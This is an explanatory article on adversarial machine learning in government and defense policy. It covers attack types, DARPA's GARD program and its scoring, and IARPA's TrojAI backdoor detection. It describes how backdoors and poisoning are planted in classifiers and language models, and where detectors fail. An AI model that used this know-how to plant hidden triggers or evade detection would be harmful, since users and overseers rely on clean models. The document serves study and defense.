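# Adversarial machine learning in government and defense AI policy documents

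## What is adversarial machine learning, and why do governments care about it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a system learns from data, and of defenses against them. For example, a spammer can word an email so that a spam filter lets it through, without breaking into any computer. Stealing the password to a server is an ordinary computer crime and falls outside the field, even if the server runs an AI model. Spam filters were among the field's first targets, in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks, and one of them coined the name "adversarial examples". The literature then grew very quickly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that as of July 2024 more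 than 11,000 papers had appeared since 2021. By then the Pentagon's research agency had run a program on defenses, and the European Union had written resistance to these attacks into its AI Act.

### How a small change flips an answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of road signs into "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". Developers train it on examples whose right answers they already know, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. They start with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each example, the formula produces a probability for every class. A loss function then calculates a single number, the loss, which is larger the further those probabilities are from the right answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to lower the loss. A neural network stacks many such formulas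 in layers, each working on the output of the one before (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*). The weights stay fixed once training ends.

An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round: leave the weights alone and ask which change to the input would *raise* the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in its standard form:

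maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in which no entry is larger than ε

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and δ the change the attacker adds. The number ε limits the size of δ. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small color photographs, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so no color value can change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes can fool a classifier. The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε, every change pushes the total in the same direction. The total then shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of input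 values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has about 150,000 input values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size and an ε of 0.007, which is under one percent of the brightness range, the total shifts by more than 10. That can easily outweigh the evidence for the right class. Random noise of the same strength does very little, because its ups and downs cancel.

Neural networks are not linear, but engineers design them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in that direction. In a test on handwritten digits, the changes were visible but did not make the digits harder for a person to read. One network misclassified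 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models learn patterns that predict the label but are brittle and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't directly use such patterns and look more like blind spots in one particular set of weights. The disagreement matters in practice because, if the brittle patterns carry real information, a model that learns to ignore them should lose some accuracy.

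Defended models lose accuracy on untouched images. The best-known defense, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. In the formula, the developer looks for the weights that make the attacker's maximum as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues got a CIFAR-10 model to 46 percent accuracy under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28 percent accuracy under attack and 93.6 percent on untouched images, compared with 99.5 percent for the best undefended model on untouched images. The defended model is therefore about six points less accurate on untouched images, and it still gets about one in four images wrong under attack.

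### The main kinds of attack

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters the input to a finished model. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case in which researchers added messages to a spam filter's training data that were marked as spam but full of words common in legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate mail.

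Ordinary testing reveals damage of that sort, but not a *backdoor*, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For *BadNets* (2017), researchers added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to a training set and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting model averaged 89.3 percent accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0 percent for a model trained on clean data, so a buyer checking it would have noticed nothing. But it classified 90.3 percent of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. A Post-it note on a real stop sign near the researchers' office had the same effect.

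Backdoors work on language models too, and an attacker needs few documents to plant one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, but much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 pages.

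*Model theft*, which NIST calls model extraction, means copying a model by querying it. Many commercial services return an exact confidence score with each answer, and for simple models each score gives an equation in the model's unknown weights. With enough equations, an attacker can solve for the weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied a digit classifier hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 2016). They had trained the classifier themselves, in their own account. An attacker may want to avoid paying per query, or may want a private copy on which to practice evasion attacks.

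Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of it. The fast gradient sign method is one example, since it needs the model's weights. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally and at most can send inputs and see the answers. Papernot and colleagues showed that such an attack can succeed. They queried a classifier run by MetaMind, trained a substitute model on its answers, and computed adversarial examples against the substitute. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24 percent of those examples wrong. The examples carry over because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a robustness figure means little without one.

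Chatbots and AI agents brought another kind of attack, *prompt injection*, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the model processes, such as a web page or an incoming email.

### The stop-sign experiment

Officials repeatedly used one experiment to explain adversarial machine learning to non-specialists. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested whether an evasion attack could work in the physical world. Most earlier attacks altered image files. A sticker on a sign, by contrast, has to work from many distances and angles, cannot alter the background, and must use colors that a printer can reproduce.

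The team wrote an algorithm to find a single pattern that would mislead the classifier across a set of photographs of the sign, which were taken under varied conditions and then further altered by software. A mask confined the pattern to patches shaped like graffiti, and a penalty term steered it away from colors that do not print well. The attack was white-box and targeted two classifiers that the team had built. The first recognized 17 common American signs with 91 percent accuracy. The second recognized German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, with 95.7 percent accuracy.

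The researchers first photographed the sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. They counted a trial as a success only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly under the same conditions and gave the altered sign the label they had chosen in advance (Speed Limit 45 for the American model, Speed Limit 80 for the German).

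| Classifier | Alteration to the stop sign | Success, fixed positions | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Printed poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers imitating lettered graffiti | 66.67% | no test |
| American signs | Black and white abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Black and white abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high, but they come from small samples. The 80 percent figure, for example, represents 12 of 15 positions. The wrong answer sometimes won by only a small margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American model classified the stickered sign as Speed Limit 45 with 37 percent confidence, compared with 31 percent for Stop.

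The setup also made the attack easier than it would be on a real road. A person cut the sign out of each image by hand before the classifier saw it. When the team cropped at random instead, the success rate for the abstract stickers fell to about 70 percent on the American model and 60 percent on the German one. A car must first find the sign in the scene, using a different kind of model called an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the attack worked on detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version did. No vehicle ever acted on a wrong label, although official accounts later described a self-driving car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign attacks on four commercial car models, and the attacks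 failed in 28 of 30 test combinations.

### Why a state has reason to worry

Armies have to expect opponents to try to fool their classifiers, while most companies can assume that nearly all inputs come from people who have no wish to do so. Armies buy systems to find tanks, aircraft and people whose survival depends on going unrecognized, and their opponents have the laboratories, money and time to develop attacks. An opponent who captures a drone may also get the model inside it, which makes white-box attacks possible. Opponents can also use poisoning, and Probasco (2026) argues in *The Data Is the Target* that the growing use of AI to analyze large bodies of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. Civilian agencies face attacks too. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that checked identities for several US state workforce agencies,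 recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes, by people seeking unemployment benefits.

Early warnings stressed neglect of the problem as much as its danger. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, announced its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The program manager, Hava Siegelmann, said there that "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML platforms". The same year Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington, said that less than one percent of AI money was going to such vulnerabilities, as Strout (2019) reported in *The 3 major security threats to AI*. It is much less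 clear how dangerous the attacks are in combat. In describing SABER, a later program that sets up a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) for battlefield AI, DARPA concedes that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown".

### The kinds of official document and their legal force

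Government texts on the subject often use similar words about robustness, but they differ widely in what they oblige anyone to do.

In a *research solicitation*, an agency describes a problem and invites proposals for funded work on it. DARPA usually does this through a Broad Agency Announcement. The SABER solicitation, for instance, asks for tools to test ground and air systems, and DARPA rules out work that would bring only "evolutionary improvements". Only those who win funding take on duties, through the agreement they sign.

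An *advisory commission report* is not binding. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, could only make recommendations. They took effect when Congress passed them into law or an agency adopted them, so judging such a report requires tracing what happened to each one.

*Voluntary guidance* includes NIST's taxonomy and the reports of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NIST states in a footnote that the taxonomy sets no legal standard and does not have "the force or effect of law". Guidance can still become binding when a contract or regulation requires people to follow it.

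*Military policy*, such as a directive from a defense ministry, is an internal order that officials and commanders have to obey. It generally applies to suppliers only through their contracts, and the ministry that issued it can rewrite it or grant exceptions.

A *statute* binds those it names, and courts or regulators can enforce it. The EU's equivalent is a regulation, such as the AI Act, and it applies directly in every member state. Legislators tend to write legal duties in general terms, so a company told to make its system resilient still has to find out how much resilience is enough.

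Engineers and other experts in standards bodies set out that detail in a *technical standard*. Standards are voluntary by default. In the EU, once the European Commission cites a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The company may choose another route, but it then has to show for itself that its system meets the legal requirement.

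## How did adversarial attacks first enter government documents?

The first US policy documents to mention adversarial machine learning did so briefly and recommended only research. A White House plan from October 2016 contained one sentence on the subject. By May 2019, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had opened programs to defend against adversarial attacks.

The military helped fund research on adversarial attacks before any of these documents appeared. The Army Research Laboratory helped pay for the black-box attack on MetaMind's classifier, which Papernot and colleagues first released in February 2016. That support came through a general cybersecurity program, so it doesn't show that the Army had singled out attacks on learning systems as a problem. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech, speaking on a panel summarized in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence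 for Cybersecurity* (2019), dated research on attacking machine learning to the early 2000s. His team had fooled a model that detects computer worms by sending fake network traffic alongside the real attack, which corrupted the data the model learned from.

### First mentions, 2016 and 2017

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set priorities for federal AI research. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, led the task force that wrote the plan.

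The plan's chapter on safety and security includes a passage titled "Securing against attacks". There NITRD, the federal computing research program that set up the task force, called adversarial machine learning a "key research area" and listed three ways to compromise an AI system: "contaminating" the training data, modifying the algorithms, and making "subtle changes to an object that prevent it from being correctly identified". The plan therefore covered both data poisoning and evasion attacks from the start.

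The passage gives little evidence. Its one example of an altered object is "prosthetics that spoof facial recognition systems", and it names no study. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed in 2016 that specially designed glasses could trick facial recognition, as the trade magazine GCN recalled in *Hardening algorithms against adversarial AI* (2018), but the plan does not mention that work. The only footnote cites DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, where autonomous programs competed to analyze and counter cyber attacks on computers, not attacks on AI.

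The plan called for "additional investments" in AI safety and security, but the passage didn't assign them to an agency or specify an amount. DARPA and IARPA started programs within three years. Matheny ran IARPA when he co-led the task force, which suggests a connection between the plan and the agency's interest but doesn't prove that the plan caused its program.

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, went further in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the Pentagon's research office. Its members heard unclassified briefings in June and July 2016, none of which had attacks on AI in its title. Parker gave one, and Peter Norvig of Google gave another. JASON used some pictures from Norvig's slides to explain adversarial examples.

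JASON's main complaint was that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability". As an illustration, JASON used an example from Goodfellow and colleagues. A network correctly classified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, although a person still sees a panda. JASON concluded that "there will always be pockets which are misclassified" and that such mistakes were "likely intolerable in DoD systems".

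Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like simple linear formulas, while JASON attributed them to the almost unknowable shape of the categories in a space with millions of dimensions. JASON also presented the panda as an engineering error, and its explanation did not consider an attacker. It therefore left out the most important point for an army, that an attacker can calculate how to reach one of the pockets every time, even if they are so rare that ordinary use seldom runs into one.

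JASON wanted the Pentagon to help build a discipline of "AI engineering" focused on the "ilities", which include resistance to attack. It compared deep learning to software in its early years, when skilled people built working products with little science behind them. It also suggested placing neural networks inside larger systems whose other parts supervise them, and testing AI "outside the boundary of expected behavior". DARPA soon funded research on resistance to attack, but it is unclear whether JASON's advice influenced that decision.

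### Promises of money, 2018 and 2019

On September 7, 2018, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. The areas it might explore included "enhancing the security and resiliency of machine learning and AI technologies". On its *AI Next Campaign* page, the agency called learning systems "easily duped" by altered inputs that would not fool a person, and warned that their training data can be corrupted. It listed these problems under "Adversarial AI" and used a separate heading, "Robust AI", for failures that need not be deliberate.

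AI Next was DARPA's plan for its own spending, so it placed no requirements on other agencies. DARPA soon followed it with GARD, announced on February 6, 2019.

Six days later, the Department of Defense published the summary of its first AI strategy. The department promised to fund research into AI systems that are "more resilient, including to hacking and adversarial spoofing", as quoted in OODA Loop's *What the Pentagon's new AI strategy means for cybersecurity* (2019). DARPA was already moving toward this with GARD. But the promise covered only research and did not oblige anyone to check whether systems already in use could resist an attack.

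Such a rule would have been hard to write at the time. Several experts had told GCN two months earlier that few best practices existed for securing AI.

### How researchers carried the subject to officials

Outside researchers were also writing directly for officials. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors from universities, companies and advocacy groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It is mostly about people who use AI to do harm, but they also warned that AI systems are themselves vulnerable to attacks such as adversarial examples and data poisoning. They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers and recommended exploring practices from computer security, such as using red teams and reporting flaws privately before publishing them. Governments did take up red teaming. In 2023, for example, the White House backed a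 public exercise in attacking chatbots at the hacker conference DEF CON. Many others had called for red teaming by then, so little of the credit can go to the report.

In December 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also paid for a two-day workshop in Berkeley, where the organizers wanted speakers to help guide the intelligence agencies' future technology investments. Casola and Ali (2019) summarized the workshop for the National Academies in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*. David Isaacson, speaking for the sponsor, said that Congress had noticed the technical advances, though he was talking largely about fake videos and images. Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the stop-sign experiment, explained evasion and poisoning in a plenary talk. Matheny, by then at Georgetown University, sat on the board that convened the event.

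Neither this workshop nor the one at which Lee spoke produced recommendations, because the Academies treat workshop proceedings as a record of what individuals said. Some speakers were more cautious than the policy documents. Lee thought practical constraints might limit what an attacker can do. David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said there were no useful measures of how robust a whole system is, from its sensors and data to the people using it. He also wanted policymakers to be better informed.

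Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University pointed out that developers often train malware detectors against simplified attacks that change only the detector's numerical inputs. A real attacker has to change the file itself, and the file must still do its damage afterward. His team's published study tested whether the simplified training protects against real attacks and found that it had limited effect for detectors that examine the structure of PDF files.

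Marcus Comiter made the most concrete proposal in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in August 2019. He argued that these attacks differ from ordinary hacking because they exploit limits of the algorithms themselves, which programmers can't simply patch. He wanted regulators to set up "AI security compliance" programs, modeled on the security rules that businesses must follow to accept payment cards. An organization would assess the risk of attack before deciding whether to use AI, make attacks harder to carry out, and plan how to respond to them. He wanted compliance to be mandatory for government uses of AI and for high-risk private ones. The United States did not pass a general law of this kind. The EU's AI Act comes closer, but it was not a response to Comiter's proposal.

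Matheny's new research center at Georgetown, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), later published introductions for policymakers. Andrew Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020) argued that the risks were too large for technologists to manage alone, and that officials had to understand them well enough to judge where using machine learning was dangerous. Tim Rudner and Helen Toner explained adversarial examples in a short 2021 paper, part of a series on AI safety. These papers were mainly meant to teach, so they contain little that a government could adopt or reject. CSET's people also had more direct ways to influence policy, such as Matheny's membership of the National Security Commission on AI.

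### TrojAI, a program to detect backdoors

IARPA's program addressed one narrow part of the problem: according to the agency's *TrojAI* page, it aimed to develop software that could inspect a finished AI model and detect a backdoor, also called a trojan, before the model was used. IARPA gave the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An enemy could plant a backdoor that makes the model classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

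IARPA invited proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. A second phase, added in 2022, covered more kinds of models and the removal of backdoors. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, while NIST and three other institutions ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

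The program assumed that the buyer of a model can't inspect how it was trained. For each round, the testers trained a large set of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams then submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, on machines with no internet connection. The main score was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in April 2024, large language models.

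Two methods did best. One, *weight analysis*, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has similar models to compare against. In a large network, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

*Trigger inversion* works backward from the misbehavior by searching for a small change that would push many different inputs to the same wrong answer. If a very small change is enough, it may be the attacker's trigger. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judged it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. It is harder with language models because the number of possible trigger phrases is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

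In the April 2024 round, which tested language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0. Every backdoor planted for that round had to work more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Detectors had done much better in a similar check on models that answer questions about a text, where scores typically dropped by less than 0.05. The perfect scores show that the detectors could find strong backdoors of a familiar type, but a buyer would need them to do more than that.

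The testers also tried reading a language model's internal activity while it processed text. A simple classifier could usually tell when a backdoor had become active, with an average best score of 0.935. But the testers trained the classifier on examples containing the trigger, and a defender who already knows the trigger has solved most of the problem.

Detectors also often raised false alarms over "natural trojans" in clean models. These are shortcuts a model may learn from its training data, such as linking cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit almost as if someone had planted them. The detectors tended to depend on details of how the testers had trained the models in a given round, and a method that worked on images needed a lot of rework before it could handle text.

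Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. Retraining models, cutting out suspicious parts and filtering inputs made attacks less likely to succeed in the teams' work, but Reese and colleagues warn that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They call large language models a "security crisis" and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The program did not test AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about the most capable systems now in use.

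Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test AI models before using them in critical systems. They also advise checking where data and models come from and monitoring models after deployment, since no single safeguard is enough. Comiter made similar proposals in 2019, and both sets of recommendations are nonbinding.

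## What did DARPA's GARD program ask for, and what did it produce?

GARD paid universities and companies to develop defenses against adversarial attacks and to build a common way of testing them. The terms are in DARPA's solicitation of February 12, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). By the time its funding ran out in 2024, GARD had produced free testing tools and new defenses but, according to its manager, no lasting solution.

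### An arms race that attackers were winning

DARPA believed attackers were ahead. Each time researchers published a defense, an improved attack soon defeated it. Attacks were also growing stronger while requiring less knowledge of the model. In the solicitation, DARPA described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" and pointed to recent theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks might be inevitable.

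DARPA saw promise in adversarial training because it works against any attack that keeps its changes to the input within a set size limit, no matter how the attacker computes them. But the training was slow, and it protected only against the kind of change the developer chose in advance. For example, a model trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may have little protection against a sticker that completely changes a few pixels.

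DARPA blamed the poor state of defense on missing theory and on piecemeal work, since researchers had designed most defenses to stop one particular attack. It also thought that the usual tests were too simple to reveal much about security. It therefore gave GARD three objectives:

1. Develop a theory of what makes learning systems vulnerable and what makes them defensible.
2. Develop defenses that work against broad categories of attack.
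3. Build a way of testing defenses in realistic scenarios, to find out which one works best in a given situation with the resources available.

In DARPA's announcement, Hava Siegelmann, the first program manager, compared the defense she wanted to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. In the solicitation, DARPA also invited ideas from biology but warned that resemblance to a living system was not evidence of robustness and that it would judge every method by how well it stopped attacks.

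### Separate teams for defense and testing

DARPA planned 48 months of work and split it between two groups. One group would work on the theory of defenses, on algorithms, or on both. The other would build a testbed, software that runs attacks against a defended model and measures the damage. DARPA barred any organization it chose for the first group from joining the second, so that no organization would evaluate its own defenses. A government evaluator, hired separately, would devise the test scenarios.

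Teams that built defenses had to protect models that process still images, and also models that process sound or video. Most earlier research had used still images, often small and simple ones. The tests were to become harder in three phases:

- **Phase 1 (12 months):** a single camera or a single source of sound.
- **Phase 2 (18 months):** several cameras or microphones, backdoor attacks, and combinations of attacks.
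- **Phase 3 (18 months):** different kinds of sensor working together, such as video with sound, and defenses that adapt during an attack.

DARPA asked for at least one physical-world test in each phase, since an attack such as a sticker on a street sign gets past any defense that only protects image files. It also asked for tests with "blind" attacks, in which the attacker cannot even query the model. Such attacks can still work because adversarial examples often carry over between models, so an army can't rely on keeping its model secret.

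DARPA limited the teams to published attacks, including any that appeared during the program, though the testbed team could adapt a published attack to a new setting. This rule kept the money on defense, but it weakened the tests. A defense could withstand every known attack and still fail against the next one, as earlier defenses had.

### How DARPA scored a defense

DARPA used two main scores, both calculated from the same four measurements of a model's accuracy:

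- N: no attack and no defense
- P: under attack, with no defense
- B: under attack, with an existing "baseline" defense
- M: under attack, with the new defense

The first score is the Defense Figure of Merit:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The denominator is the accuracy that the attack removes, and the numerator is the part of it that the new defense restores. A defense that restores none of the lost accuracy scores 0, and one that restores all of it scores 1.

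The second score is the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

It compares the accuracy that the new defense wins back with the accuracy that the baseline wins back. Anything above 1 beats the baseline. DARPA set minimum goals for both scores, which a team had to exceed:

| Input | Phase 1 (DFOM, DIBD) | Phase 2 (DFOM, DIBD) | Phase 3 (DFOM, DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
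| Images | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.7, 2 | 0.95, 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.7, 10 | 0.95, 100 |

Suppose an image classifier is 90 percent accurate, and an attack cuts that to 20 percent. Under the same attack, accuracy is 45 percent with the baseline defense and 55 percent with a new defense. The new defense recovers 35 of the 70 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline recovers 25 points, so the DIBD is 35/25, or 1.4. Both scores pass Phase 1 and fail Phase 2.

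Suppose the new defense is perfect and brings accuracy back to 90 percent. Its DFOM is 1, but its DIBD is 70/25, or 2.8, which is still below the Phase 3 goal of 3.

This happens because the DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. A perfect defense has a DFOM of 1, so the highest possible DIBD is 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. A team could exceed 3 only if the baseline recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video, the goal of 100 required a baseline that recovered less than one percent of the lost accuracy. In the example, the baseline's accuracy would have to be below 20.7 percent, compared with 20 percent for the model with no defense.

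DARPA did not explain these numbers. It may have expected the baselines for sound to be almost useless, since it noted that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system or a defense against one. But its example of a baseline was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses available. That method scored 46 percent on attacked CIFAR-10 images. If that score is the baseline, and an undefended model scores 95 percent on untouched images and close to zero under attack, a perfect defense gets a DIBD of about 2.1. GARD called for much larger images than CIFAR-10's, so its limit could have been different.

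Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy when it is not under attack. The new defense in the example would pass Phase 1 even if it reduced accuracy on untouched images from 90 to 60 percent. DARPA also planned to consider other measures, including computing time, energy use and false alarms, and said that a defense could exceed a goal and still require too many resources to use.

### What DARPA left out

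The Pentagon funded GARD, but the program excluded military systems and military data. DARPA classed it as basic research into the limits of machine learning "under general adversarial assumptions" and told the testbed team not to imitate any particular military system. GARD could therefore show that a defense worked on public test data, but others would have to test it on military systems such as drones.

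DARPA also excluded robustness to ordinary noise, such as a grainy picture, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that random noise almost never would. JASON had missed this point in its report two years earlier.

The other exclusions kept GARD on attacks that make a model give wrong answers. DARPA excluded attacks that steal data from a model, as well as conventional computer security for systems that contain one. It also declined to fund methods that only detect an attack, because detection doesn't provide the right answer. It accepted detection as one part of a defense, since a system that detects an attack can shut off further input.

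### The public tools

Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, succeeded Siegelmann. In the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, he recalled that Siegelmann had to leave DARPA unexpectedly and that he took over shortly before the work began. GARD had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, and companies did most of the testing.

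In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released four resources to the public:

- **Armory** is the testbed. A tester chooses a model, a defense and a scenario, and Armory runs the attacks under the same conditions each time, so that other people can repeat the result. Two Six Technologies, a defense contractor, was its main developer.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a library of attacks and defenses for developers who build AI systems. It began outside GARD, at IBM, and the program paid to improve it. Armory takes many of its attacks from ART.
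- **APRICOT** is a set of photographs for testing attacks on object detectors. The photographs show printed adversarial patches in real surroundings. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, supplied the program's datasets.
- **Google's self-study repository** contains defenses that Google Research knew to be broken. Each is based on a common idea, and students practice by finding out why it fails.

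The last of these addressed a problem DARPA had seen repeatedly, in which researchers believed a defense worked against a whole range of attacks, then discovered that a slightly different attack defeated it. Draper hoped open testing would do for AI what it had done for cryptography, where outsiders try to break each new method and people come to trust the ones that survive.

### What the published tests show

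In *Scenarios*, Armory's developers published results for several GARD scenarios, using ordinary models with simple, existing defenses. The results don't cover the defenses that GARD's teams invented, so they don't show whether any team met DARPA's goals. They do show the performance the teams had to beat, and they reveal some problems with the DIBD.

In one scenario, a classifier sorted unaltered overhead photographs into 45 types of scene with 93 percent accuracy. When the testers added the same faint pattern to every photograph, accuracy fell to 6 percent. The baseline defense compressed each photograph as a JPEG file before classification, which brought accuracy back up to 40 percent. Compression removes fine detail, which can include much of a faint pattern.

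That figure probably overstates the baseline's performance, because the testers had computed the pattern against the undefended model, and an attacker who knew about the compression could account for it. Measured against that baseline, even a perfect defense would have a DIBD of 87/34, or about 2.6, and could not have reached the Phase 3 goal.

The same compression did not help against a visible patch covering up to a quarter of the picture. Accuracy was 23 percent without the defense and 21 percent with it. The DIBD is misleading here because its denominator is negative. Any defense that improved accuracy would get a negative score, while one that lowered accuracy to 10 percent would score 6.5 and appear to meet every image goal for DIBD.

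The table gives some of the results from Armory, with the highest DIBD that a perfect defense could have achieved in each case.

| Test | Attack | Accuracy, no attack | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, baseline defense | Highest possible DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead photographs | One faint pattern on every picture | 93% | 6% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Overhead photographs | Visible patch | 93% | 23% | 21% | No meaningful score |
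| Video clips | Very small changes, concentrated on key frames | 92% | 0% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Video clips | Altered border covering 10% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 3% | 31 |
| Radar and optical satellite images | Patch covering 5% of one sensor's image | 58% | 0% | 0% | No score (division by zero) |

The video results raise particular problems for DARPA's goals. Against very small changes to key frames, compressing the video worked so well that even a perfect defense would have missed the Phase 1 goal of 1.3. Compression hardly worked against the altered border, but the highest possible DIBD was still only 31, far below the Phase 3 goal of 100. The tests used 100 clips, and the model classified 92 of them correctly without an attack. If the baseline recovers even one clip, the DIBD can't exceed 92. With so few clips, a difference of one can also change the score a lot.

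The satellite test showed that adding a second sensor does not in itself protect a model from attack, at least when the model has not learned to detect disagreement between its sensors. The model combined radar and optical images of the same place. When the testers altered either image alone, with a patch covering a twentieth of it, the model got every answer wrong.

Compression also failed as a defense for speech recognition and object detection. A speech recognition model got about 10 percent of words wrong on clean recordings. An attack that added noise with a hundredth of the speech's power raised that to 46 percent, and with MP3 compression, it was 53 percent. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports results for object detectors on a successor to APRICOT. Software can insert a new patch into the successor's photographs as though someone had printed it and placed it there. The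 attacker aimed to make the detector label the patch as a chosen object. The stronger of two attacks succeeded 99 percent of the time, with or without JPEG compression.

This supports DARPA's original complaint about narrow defenses. Compression takes little computation and looks effective against faint changes, so a team that tested it only on those could easily have declared it a success.

### No defense "perfect forever"

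GARD initially aimed for a guarantee, as its name suggests. Siegelmann said in the 2019 announcement that machine learning had to be "incapable of being deceived". Draper expected much less. About a year before the funding ended, he told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could find a single defense that would be "perfect forever", because nobody had found one in conventional computer security either.

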